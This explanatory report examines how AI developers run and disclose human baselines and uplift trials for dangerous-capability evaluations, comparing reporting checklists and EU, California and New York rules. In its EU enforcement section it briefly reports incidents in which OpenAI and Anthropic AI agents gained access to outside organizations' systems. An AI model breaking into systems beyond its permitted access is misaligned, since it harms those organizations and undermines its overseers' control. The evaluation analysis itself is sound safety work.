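In AI research, the people a model might help are the developer's own employees. Anthropic did not yet need to ask them about uplift in February 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 23% of a set of hard software problems. Anthropic required 50% before it would regard a model as able to do software tasks that take people two to eight hours, and it reasoned that a model that failed at such tasks could not replace an entry-level researcher. Once models pass tests like these, the tests can no longer rule out that possibility, and employees' estimates of how much a model helps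 them become one of the few quick sources of evidence.

A survey can produce very different numbers depending on how the company summarizes it. Suppose five researchers say that AI lets them do 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2 and 10 times as much work. The mean is about 3.3, the median is 2 and the geometric mean is about 2.4. With so few people, one very high answer can determine whether the company reports that output "doubled" or "more than tripled". A report should give the number of respondents and the range of their answers as well as the summary.

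The choice of respondents can matter even more. If a tenth of the staff work five times as fast with AI and the rest one and a half times as fast, the average for the company is 1.85. A survey sent only to the heaviest users would give an average of 5. Heavy users know best what the model can do, but they are a poor sample for estimating its effect on the company. Readers also need to know how many people received the survey and how many answered.

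The wording of the question changes the answer too. "How much faster do you finish the work you do with AI?" and "How much faster does the company make progress because of AI?" sound similar. But if AI makes half of a researcher's work four times as fast and doesn't affect the other half, the work as a whole goes only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6

times as fast. Even that may not make research progress 1.6 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power, and researchers may spend the saved time on ideas that they would once have considered too minor to pursue.

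All of these problems add to the basic weakness of self-reports, which is that nobody works through the same month with both the older and the newer model. Employees may also know that a high estimate could push their employer over a threshold and lead to new restrictions, or they may be proud of the product. Random assignment removes most of these difficulties. METR's pilot on a fixed research task, for example, did not require anyone to imagine working with the older model. However, the pilot covered only one kind of task, whereas a survey can ask about the whole job.

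From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR studied employee surveys, staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast.

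The doubling is stronger evidence than a survey because it is based on the models' performance rather than employees' impressions. But it compares one company before and after, with no control arm, and attributing the change to AI still requires judgment. According to Lorica, different ways of analyzing the benchmarks also give estimates from 1.1 times the previous pace, which would be little acceleration, to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

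Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing. Anthropic has a better case for withholding this evidence than for leaving out the size of a trial, or the number of employees who answered a survey and the question they answered. Data on how a company trains its models could help its competitors, while those details hardly could.

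The uncertainty has led to disagreement over a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research. In November, Mowshowitz cited METR's estimate in objecting to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold either. When the plausible range runs from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace, a company can defend either answer, so the rule for handling that uncertainty matters more than the estimate. An early warning threshold ought to count as crossed when crossing is plausible, because its purpose is to give warning before there is proof.

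### Developers without a published trial

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven developers. It listed one trial, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The list omits OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, so it isn't a complete history. It suggests that trials were rare in the reports current at the time, but it is weaker evidence that the other companies had never run one.

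Outside researchers have filled part of the gap with studies such as the Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot. A developer can cite these studies, but they give limited support to claims about its current models. Participants in the Active Site trial chose freely among three companies' models, so the trial did not measure the effect of any one of them. All three companies have since released much stronger models.

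In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI calls it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. This is a good reason to add safeguards without waiting for a trial to prove that a model is dangerous, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Once those safeguards are in place, a trial with novices could change the decision mainly by showing that they are unnecessary. A developer has little reason to spend months running a trial if it might not trust that result enough to act on it.

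Such a trial would still be useful for testing the safeguards. A developer could assign novices to use the internet alone, the model as released, or the same model with its safeguards removed, and give all three groups a harmless task that the safeguards treat as dangerous. If 10%, 13% and 40% of the groups succeeded, respectively, the safeguards would have removed 27 of the 30 percentage points that the model could add. If 35% of the novices using the released model succeeded instead, the safeguards would have removed only 5 points, and people would still be getting most of the model's help.

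## Proposed checklists for baselines and uplift trials

Existing checklists cover most of the details missing from developers' reports. Medical researchers have had a checklist for randomized trials since 1996, and AI researchers have written several of their own since 2025.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues wrote a checklist for human baselines. They drew it from research on measurement and AI evaluation, then used it to review 115 published baselines. It covers design, recruitment, execution, analysis and documentation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, who cite it often, its advice includes calculating how many people a baseline needs, adapting tests built for models so that people can take them easily, and giving participants enough time and reward to do their best. Much of this advice is about how to run a baseline well, whereas McCaslin and colleagues' own standard, STREAM, covers only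 what a developer publishes about one.

### How STREAM scores a baseline

STREAM grew out of an earlier checklist by team member Luca Righetti for reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors expanded it separately, and McCaslin and colleagues merged the results. Twenty-three experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies commented on drafts. Five people used a nearly final version to score the same two model reports, so that the team could reword criteria that readers interpreted differently.

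Version 1, published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for benchmarks in chemistry and biology. No single test has to meet all 28, because some of them are alternatives. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20, and three of those concern the baseline:

- Who took the test. The minimum is the number of people and, for experts, their field and their education or experience. Full credit also requires an account of how the developer recruited them, including anything that could bias the sample.
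- How they scored. The minimum is a suitable summary, such as the average. Full credit also requires a measure of uncertainty and any important differences between the people's test and the model's.
- What conditions they worked under. The minimum is the time limit and the resources they could use. Full credit also requires their incentives, the time they actually spent, and any problems, such as poor motivation.

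A report earns 1 point on a criterion if it meets the minimum and all or most of the remaining requirements, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 if it falls short of the minimum. The half point is credit for a good-faith effort. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns the full point on every criterion.

Suppose a model report contains this invented sentence:

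> The model scored 44% on a 100-question virology test, exceeding the human expert average of 36%.

It earns 0.5 out of 3. The average meets the minimum for results, but readers learn nothing about the experts or their working conditions. A second draft might read:

> The model averaged 44% on 100 questions. Twelve virologists with PhDs averaged 36% on the same questions. They had up to eight hours and could use the internet but not AI.

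This meets all three minimums and earns 1.5. Readers still can't tell how much the average might change with twelve other virologists, or whether these twelve made an effort. A third draft earns all 3 points:

> Twelve virologists answered the same 100 questions as the model. All had a PhD in virology and between 3 and 20 years of laboratory work since. Eight responded to a professional society's advertisement, and those eight referred the other four. Five worked at one institute. The twelve averaged 36% (95% confidence interval 26.5% to 45.5%), and the model averaged 44% over ten runs. The virologists had up to eight hours and took 5.5 on average. They could use the internet but not AI. The model had no internet access. Each virologist earned $150 an hour, plus $200 for a score above 50%. Two said afterwards that they had rushed the last 20 questions.

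The full version is under 120 words. It undermines the original claim because the model's score falls inside the experts' confidence interval, and the rushed answers may also have lowered the human score. A developer could keep "exceeding" and still earn all 3 points, because STREAM's baseline criteria cover what a report discloses and leave readers to judge the claim.

### When there is no human baseline

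A report without a human score must instead explain why a human comparison was infeasible or would not be informative, and offer another way to interpret the model's score. To get full credit for the explanation, it must also include evidence, such as a cost estimate. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of questions that fall under US export controls, where the developer could recruit only "US persons" and might wait 6 to 12 months for approval in each technical area.

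Developers can increasingly argue that human scores are no longer informative because models have overtaken the experts. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on its fixed sets of questions. A report that makes this argument should still describe the earlier human baseline it relies on, so that readers can check the comparison. For example, xAI called Grok 4 "superhuman" by comparing it with virologists who may have taken a harder version of the test. Readers could not have noticed this possible mismatch if a later report had omitted the human score.

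The alternative comparison can be another model's score or experts' opinions about which scores would be worrying. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe eight biosecurity experts who agree over three rounds of discussion that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be highly concerning. Using experts' opinions is better than comparing with another model, which can hide a gradual increase in danger. If each of four releases scores 5 points more than the last, the total rise is 20 points, but each time the developer can truthfully report that its model is only slightly ahead of one already available. Reflection AI's rating of Beam has this weakness, because it depends on what the model adds beyond comparable open-weight models.

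### Checklists for randomized trials

STREAM's main criteria do not cover uplift trials, but an appendix offers provisional advice based on interviews with several people who had run them. In it, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers report how they chose the task, what they meant by "novice", what AI training participants had, which safeguards were on, and what the trial was too small to show. The interviewees also described trade-offs that a report should explain. Testing a complete project shows whether people can put the steps together, while testing one step shows in more detail where they go wrong. Letting participants choose their own method is more realistic, but a laboratory may only be able to equip them for one. Many interviewees doubted that planning an attack on paper, the kind of task Anthropic used in 2025, is a good stand-in for carrying one out.

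The appendix also refers readers to resources from other fields, including CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), the checklist that many medical journals endorse. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe its fourth version in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They collected published criticisms of the previous version, turned them into possible changes and asked 317 people to rate these in the first of three survey rounds. Thirty experts then discussed the results over two days. The new checklist has 30 items and a diagram showing how many people entered, left and completed each arm of the trial.

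Many CONSORT items suit uplift trials with little change. CONSORT calls for a description of the other care each group received during a trial, which in an uplift trial would include any AI that the control arm used. It also calls for details of how the treatment was actually delivered, which would cover how much people in the treatment arm used the model. For outcomes such as success or failure, it calls for both absolute and relative effects, so a developer that followed it and reported that its model doubled the success rate would also have to give the two rates.

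CONSORT also has extensions for particular kinds of trial. The crossover extension would suit the part of *LLM Novice Uplift* in which ten people alternated between working with and without AI, and the pilot study extension would suit the Los Alamos experiment. The extension for clinical trials of AI adds 14 items, including the software version.

Gipiškis and colleagues argue that these medical checklists assume the treatment stays the same, but a developer can update a model mid-trial. Their 33 guidelines, published in May 2026, combine standards from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering with new advice for AI trials. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to suggest candidate guidelines, then selected and revised the final list themselves. The guidelines cover how to design, analyze and report a trial.

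Some of the guidelines deal with problems that are rare in medicine. Researchers should measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to arms, and make sure skilled users don't all end up in one arm. They should disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing, including free access to the model. They should also record harms to participants, such as relying too heavily on AI. The guideline that both arms should use identical interfaces, with the AI features disabled in the control arm, is harder to follow. That works for a writing program with an optional assistant, but in a trial that compares a chatbot with the open internet, the difference in interface is part of the treatment.

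Gipiškis and colleagues also provide a template for stating a result. It names the people and the task, the AI access they had, the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the length of the study. The Active Site result fits it well:

> Novices were assigned either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models, and had eight weeks to attempt three laboratory tasks. Being assigned the AI models changed the share who succeeded at all three by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). Applying this result to other people, tasks or models requires more evidence.

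Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4 does not fit the template, which attributes the effect to the AI, because Anthropic did not say whether it assigned people to groups at random.

The guidelines on sample size are the most expensive to follow. When researchers have no earlier results, Gipiškis and colleagues suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At their preferred significance level of 0.005, a two-sided test with 80% power would need about 170 to 300 people per arm. The Active Site trial had about 76 per arm. Testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes roughly four times as many participants.

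They are wary of letting researchers adopt only some of the guidelines, because a strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. That is right for trial design, because a large sample doesn't help if the control arm was secretly using the model. The argument is less convincing for reporting, because a developer that publishes the number of dropouts in each arm has helped its readers even if it can't share participants' data.

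Developers still have to choose the task themselves when using a checklist. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend first describing the attacker explicitly, including motives and resources, and deriving the measure of success from that description. Researchers can then add obstacles the attacker might face, such as limited time or mislabeled samples, which people without AI may find hard to diagnose. STREAM similarly recommends that developers state which kind of attacker each test concerns.

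In May 2026, Gipiškis and colleagues still described STREAM as a standard only for benchmarks, and the next two general proposals did little to fill the gap. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), published in June, has a general list that includes brief items on calibrating baselines and reporting ethical safeguards for human participants. In July, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that human baselines be statistically robust, but leaves uplift trials out of its scope and refers readers to suggestions that the research organization RAND published in 2025.

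### Details that could help an attacker

A developer may fear that a detailed report would help someone misuse its model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, addressed this concern in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which sorts information by who should see it. The public should learn about participants' expertise and experience with AI, the human baseline, and the study's limitations. Detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat should go only to trusted groups, such as government agencies and other developers. Ways to exploit a particular model should stay with those responsible for fixing it.

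The tiers are especially restrictive about uplift trials, whose detailed methods "should remain among trusted networks, or kept private". A developer could cite this to justify leaving out almost anything about a trial. But the Frontier Model Forum also wants reports to discuss statistical power, and readers can't judge a trial's power without the number of people in each arm.

Public disclosure may also depend on the result. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and adds that researchers may choose to keep most potentially harmful information private when a model crosses a threshold. Withholding the dangerous findings themselves is reasonable. But if developers also withheld the design of worrying trials, outsiders could check only the reassuring ones. Readers would soon treat a missing description as a sign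 of danger, which would partly defeat the purpose of withholding it. Developers can avoid both problems if they decide, before seeing any results, which design details to publish.

For details that really are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer can publish an attestation from an outside body, such as a government AI security institute, and STREAM then does not penalize the omission. How much this reassures readers depends on the wording. "The institute received the list of participants" gives readers almost no information. "The institute confirmed that all 12 participants had worked with live viruses in the past five years, and considers them a suitable comparison for this test" gives them most of what they need without identifying anyone. The developer should send the details while the trial is under way, rather than in the last days before a release, so that the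 institute has enough time to check them.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares STREAM, the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, Gipiškis and colleagues' guidelines and CONSORT. It omits Wei and colleagues' checklist because STREAM's baseline criteria draw heavily on it.

| Item | STREAM | Forum tiers | 33 guidelines | CONSORT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' background | Minimum | Public | Required, including skill with AI | Required for each arm |
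| Reason for the sample size | Not listed | Power public, as a limitation | Required | Required, with all assumptions |
| Time limit and tools | Minimum | Not listed separately | Study setting and time spent | Enough detail to repeat the trial |
| Pay and other incentives | Full credit | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Broken rules, such as forbidden AI use | Full credit, if there were problems | Not listed | Tracked in each arm | Adherence and other care in each arm |
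| Uncertainty in human results | Full credit | Not listed separately | Required | Required |
| Dropouts in each arm | Not listed | Not listed | Required | Required, with reasons |
| Plans made before the results | Whether the developer registered the results that would change its conclusion | Not listed | Full plan and any departures from it | Registration, plan and changes |
| Participants' data | Not listed | Private datasets withheld | Shared without identifying details | Where and how to get them |

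None of the four checklists is enough on its own for an uplift trial. CONSORT covers dropouts thoroughly but has no item on participants' pay, which STREAM does cover. STREAM omits dropouts, which rarely matter on a short written test. A developer could use CONSORT as its main list, then add STREAM's items on incentives and safeguards, along with the item on skill with AI from Gipiškis and colleagues.

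### Cost and release schedules

Reporting a baseline takes little work once somebody has run it. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and find that a few sentences are enough for many criteria. Reed and colleagues, who compared three model reports against STREAM, think developers could make easy improvements by copying one another's best practices.

Running the baseline costs more, though perhaps less than developers fear. In McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical example, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, which comes to at most $24,000 in wages, plus a few thousand dollars in bonuses. Finding the experts and checking their work would add to this. For comparison, the METR essay estimates that the entire Virology Capabilities Test cost about $400,000.

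A developer that can afford only a few experts can still make a useful, narrower claim. If its model outscores four of the five virologists tested, the developer can report that result, but should not claim that the model outperforms virologists in general. It can also baseline fewer fields. If a developer can afford 12 experts for a test that covers four fields, assigning three to each would reveal little about expert performance in any field. If virology matters most for its safety decision, it could instead recruit 12 virologists, have them answer only the virology questions, and state that it has no baseline for the other fields.

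Uplift trials are much more expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year of full-time work, though the METR essay suggests future trials could be faster. Most of the costs are fixed, so developers could save money by sharing a trial. At the planned size of 72 people per arm, two companies running separate trials would need 288 participants. Sharing a control arm would reduce that to 216 and make results for the two models easier to compare.

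Even with shared trials, timing remains a problem. If developers run large trials only about twice a year, as the METR essay proposes, a report published between trials should name the models that the last trial covered and explain why its result still applies. Suppose a January trial finds that a model raises novices' success by 2 percentage points, and in April the company releases a model that scores 15 points higher on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The report should acknowledge that the January trial no longer shows that the company's newest model gives novices little help. STREAM also asks developers to predict how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, a period that would cover most of the gap between trials.

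The essay also mentions a continuous trial, in which new participants join as new models appear, for periods when developers need constant evidence. The researchers would have to keep recruiting for the control arm too. If they compared this month's AI users with people who worked without AI a year earlier, changes in the internet or in who volunteers could look like an effect of the new model.

### Good reports of bad studies

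A developer could earn full credit on STREAM's baseline criteria with a worthless baseline. Suppose it gives three of its own programmers a virology test, with ten minutes, no internet access and no reward for doing well. If it reports all this, along with their average score, a confidence interval and that they were its employees, it gets 3 out of 3. A company that tested 30 well-paid virologists but didn't report the time limit would score lower, so ranking developers by STREAM score would favor the weaker baseline.

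McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures only reporting and should not be used to directly decide whether a model is safe. Hopewell and colleagues also say that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality. The scores are still useful because complete reporting makes bad studies easy to recognize. Readers who learn about the three programmers will ignore the comparison, but they might have been persuaded if the report had called them "human testers".

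Full disclosure also doesn't guarantee that the numbers are right. Gipiškis and colleagues cite research on the social and behavioral sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. They regard disclosure as the lowest of four levels of openness. The higher levels are sharing the data and code, having an independent party verify them, and having other researchers repeat the analysis or the study. STREAM's baseline criteria stop at disclosure, except where an outside body attests to sensitive details.

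Gipiškis and colleagues hope that funders and governments will use their checklist to judge the quality of studies. The checklist could be more informative than a reporting score because it covers trial design. But they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and they want experts to review and pilot the checklist before anyone bases policy on it.

More evidence supports CONSORT. A review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, found that trials in medical journals that endorse CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than trials in journals that don't. Hopewell and colleagues caution that this does not prove CONSORT caused the difference. Journals that endorse it may be more careful in other ways.

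Medical journals can also refuse to publish a trial until its authors supply the missing details. A developer publishes its own model report, so unless a law or code requires those details, nobody can send it back for revision. Hopewell and colleagues recommend that researchers submit a completed checklist showing where in the paper each item appears, which would help even without an editor. A developer could attach such a checklist to its model report, with a page number for every item it covers and a reason for every item it leaves out.

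## What codes, laws and evaluator standards require

Research checklists such as STREAM are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require the largest developers to report on severe risks. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027. Some of these duties are to publish information, and others are to give it to officials. We can compare how much each rule demands by checking whether a report could comply if all it revealed about the people tested was "experts scored 40%".

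### The report that EU officials receive

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and limit "systemic" risks, such as help with making biological weapons. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply, but developers can use other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

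A developer that signs the Code must send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. This document, called a Model Report, is separate from the card the developer publishes. It must include all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk and describe how the developer ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and "how the scores compare to human baselines (where applicable)".

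The Code doesn't list what a developer must disclose about the participants in a human baseline. Its phrase "where applicable" doesn't require a developer to have a baseline, or to explain why it has none, which STREAM would require. Human uplift studies appear only in a list of example methods, alongside benchmarks and adversarial testing.

Under the Code, a developer that runs an uplift trial has to describe it like any other evaluation. Anthropic did not state in its public account of its May 2025 trial whether it assigned people to groups at random. A report to the AI Office that left this out would not adequately explain how the developer ran the trial. The Code also requires evaluations to have internal validity. Its glossary gives examples of ways to demonstrate this, including large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and blinding, but a developer could meet the standard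 in other ways.

The Code is much more specific about the model and the evaluators than about the people tested:

| Subject | Model or evaluators | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Evaluators should have, for example, a relevant PhD or three years' relevant work | Not specified |
| Elicitation | State-of-the-art effort to bring out the model's abilities | Not specified |
| Examples of answers | At least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs per relevant test | Not specified |
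| Time | At least 20 business days suits most evaluations | Not specified |

Under these rules, a developer could spend weeks eliciting its model's capabilities and then compare it with experts who had ten minutes per question. The suggested minimum of 20 business days covers the evaluators' whole job, from designing a test to analyzing the results. That is half the length of the Active Site trial's laboratory phase, so a developer that allows only the minimum leaves too little time for such a trial.

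Read literally, the Code could allow a developer to report only that "experts scored 40%" and the model scored 44%, even to the AI Office, because that shows how the scores compare. But the Code also requires "any information relevant to understanding" the results, and signatories agree to interpret its terms in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The AI Office could reasonably argue that nobody can understand the 40% without knowing who the experts were and what conditions they worked under. This reading is more convincing, but the Code also makes the level of detail proportionate to the risk, so developers have room to disagree.

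The rules on accepting risk also put some pressure on developers to report uncertainty. They require signatories to define measurable risk tiers and add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in their assessments. A developer whose trial finds an uplift ratio below its limit, as Anthropic's did for Claude Sonnet 4, can't properly justify that margin without a confidence interval.

### What the public receives

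The AI Office normally gets the full report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report first and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report has to explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the section that compares the model with people. Officials may therefore not see those comparisons until three weeks after customers start using the model.

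The AI Office can also request a detailed description of every evaluation, and the developer must keep this documentation for at least ten years after release. A developer that left the experts' time limit out of its report would still have to supply it if officials asked.

The public is entitled to much less. A signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results at a high level, and the signatory can remove sensitive commercial information. Reporting the baseline as "Experts scored 40%" would satisfy this duty, and a summary that left out the experts could too.

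Such a summary can keep even harmless facts about a baseline from the people best placed to spot a problem. If a developer tested protein engineers and called them virology experts, an official who reads the full report might miss the mismatch that virologists would notice at once.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

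The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. In December, Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and manage risks. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office wrote to them about incidents in which their AI agents had gained access to outside organizations' systems. The Office had already judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

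The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. External evaluation is the closest of these to human baselines, but the focus so far has been on the agents' break-ins. The AI Office decided that voluntary documents were not enough, which suggests it is willing to ask for details a developer has left out.

The AI Office may not have the staff to do this for every baseline. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a statement accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's drafters called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100. They expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but each company may release several models a year, with dozens of tests for each.

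### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

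SB 53 doesn't require human baselines, uplift trials or any details about participants. A published summary could comply if it said only that "experts scored 40%", or if it gave no human score. Yet the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law leaves developers to decide who counts as an expert and how to tell whether a model has reached that level.

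The AI Office receives a fuller version of these assessments, but California's officials don't. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries could cover models doing AI research inside the company, but developers don't have to say in them how many employees answered a survey about that use.

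Two other provisions could make it risky for a developer to report a human score without explaining how it was chosen. One prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company states that its model is "below expert level" in virology without disclosing that its expert score was the highest among 50 experts. The model may have outscored 45 of them. Although the score is accurate, California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could argue that the statement misleads readers about the danger.

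The other provision requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework promised to describe the participants in every baseline and trial, omitting those descriptions could cost the developer up to $1 million per violation. The developer must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. That explanation would be an obvious place to adopt a reporting checklist. But no developer has to make such promises, and the penalty for breaking them may discourage some from doing so.

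The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed, in June 2025, would have required developers to keep enough information about their tests for third parties to replicate them. Replicating a human baseline requires knowing the participants' qualifications, time limit and tools, so developers would have had to record these, but not publish them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. As in California, large developers must publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The act also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like California's law, it doesn't require details about human participants, so a developer could comply by reporting only that "experts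 scored 40%".

### Guidance from government institutes

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It does not cover uplift trials or assessments that need specialists to judge whether a model performs at a professional level. It also does not cover how to interpret results, the stage at which a weak human comparison does the most harm.

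The guidance advises, in a section on choosing benchmarks, that human baselines should be statistically robust. An evaluator could follow this advice by checking that enough experts took the test, then publish only their score, such as 40%. The guidance also recommends reporting results with standard errors or confidence intervals, but doesn't specify whether this applies to human results. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, which also covers automated tests rather than studies of people.

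*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a note from Canada's innovation department (ISED), addresses everyone who evaluates AI, including developers, and covers more than automated tests. It recommends that evaluators disclose, at a minimum, a test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the limits on interpreting the results and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

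The Canadian note has no specific guidance on the people a model is compared with. An evaluator who followed its example closely would report the model's 83% with an interval and the experts' 40% without one. The example's method also wouldn't suit the experts' score, because it ignores differences between people. Under the note, however, evaluators should give readers enough information to interpret results accurately, and a careful evaluator would take that to include details about the experts.

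### AEF-1 and independent evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard deals mainly with whether an outside evaluator has enough access and independence. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, describes how it complies. SecureBio chooses its own methods, discloses its funding, and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information before publication, but not to hide unfavorable findings.

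For each assessment, SecureBio discloses the tests and tools it used, the results, and the model versions it had access to. This list doesn't mention baseliners or trial participants, so a report could cover everything on it with "experts scored 40%" as its only information about the human baseline. The list is part of a broader commitment to give readers enough detail to interpret the results properly. A score alone would meet that commitment only if readers could easily find the baseline conditions elsewhere, as they can for the Virology Capabilities Test, for which SecureBio has published them.

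AEF-1 doesn't bind the developer, so it can quote SecureBio's result in its own model report and leave out the conditions. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement when public disclosure is appropriate, to keep its findings from being taken out of context. It also publishes corrections, which would be useful if it later found that a model and the experts had taken different versions of a test.

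SecureBio gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't train a model to do well on particular questions. This precaution also makes it harder for developers to check a comparison themselves, because they can't compare their model with the experts question by question. SecureBio can do this and publish the result without revealing any questions.

### Making the general duties specific

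The table applies the same test to each document.

| Document | Mentions human comparisons | Is "experts scored 40%" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, report to the AI Office | Yes, where applicable | Literally yes, but the AI Office could object |
| EU Code, public summary | No | Yes |
| SB 53 | No | Yes, unless it makes a statement about risk misleading |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes |
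| Network guidance | Yes, baselines should be robust | Yes, if the evaluator has checked the baseline |
| ISED note | No | Yes for the listed items, doubtful under its general aim |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | No | Yes for the listed items, doubtful under its general aim |

The AI Office could resolve the doubt about the Code without a new law. The Code's drafters recommended that the Office issue guidance as the technology develops and review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review around mid-2027. The Office could use its guidance to clarify that comparing a model with a human baseline includes reporting the number of people tested, their qualifications, their time and tools, and the spread of their scores. A developer that ran its own baseline should already have this information, and one that reused a published baseline could usually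 copy it from the original study.

Guidance on the full report would help only officials, because the Code requires so little of the public summary. The AI Office could encourage developers to publish the same few sentences about the people tested that they give officials, or to explain which details would be dangerous to reveal. A developer would then find it harder to tell officials that its experts were 12 protein engineers while telling the public only that they were "experts".

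## What model reports disclose about human baselines

A developer that reuses a published baseline can report only the details that the original researchers wrote down. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 published baselines, up from 113 in their earlier workshop paper, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025). They concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models, although claims of "super-human" performance are common. A developer may therefore be unable to state the experts' time limit because the study it cites never gave one. Wei and colleagues put their data online, so others can check their judgments.

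Their review covers the studies that produce human scores. Other researchers have looked at what developers do with those scores in model reports.

### Expert scores missing from OpenAI's 2024 report

When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, it rated the model's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as "medium". Under OpenAI's framework at the time, a model rated "high" would meaningfully help anyone with basic training make a known weapon, and OpenAI could not have released it without more safeguards. OpenAI argued that o1-preview fell short of "high" because making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that models can't replace. It had not finished its laboratory study, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests.

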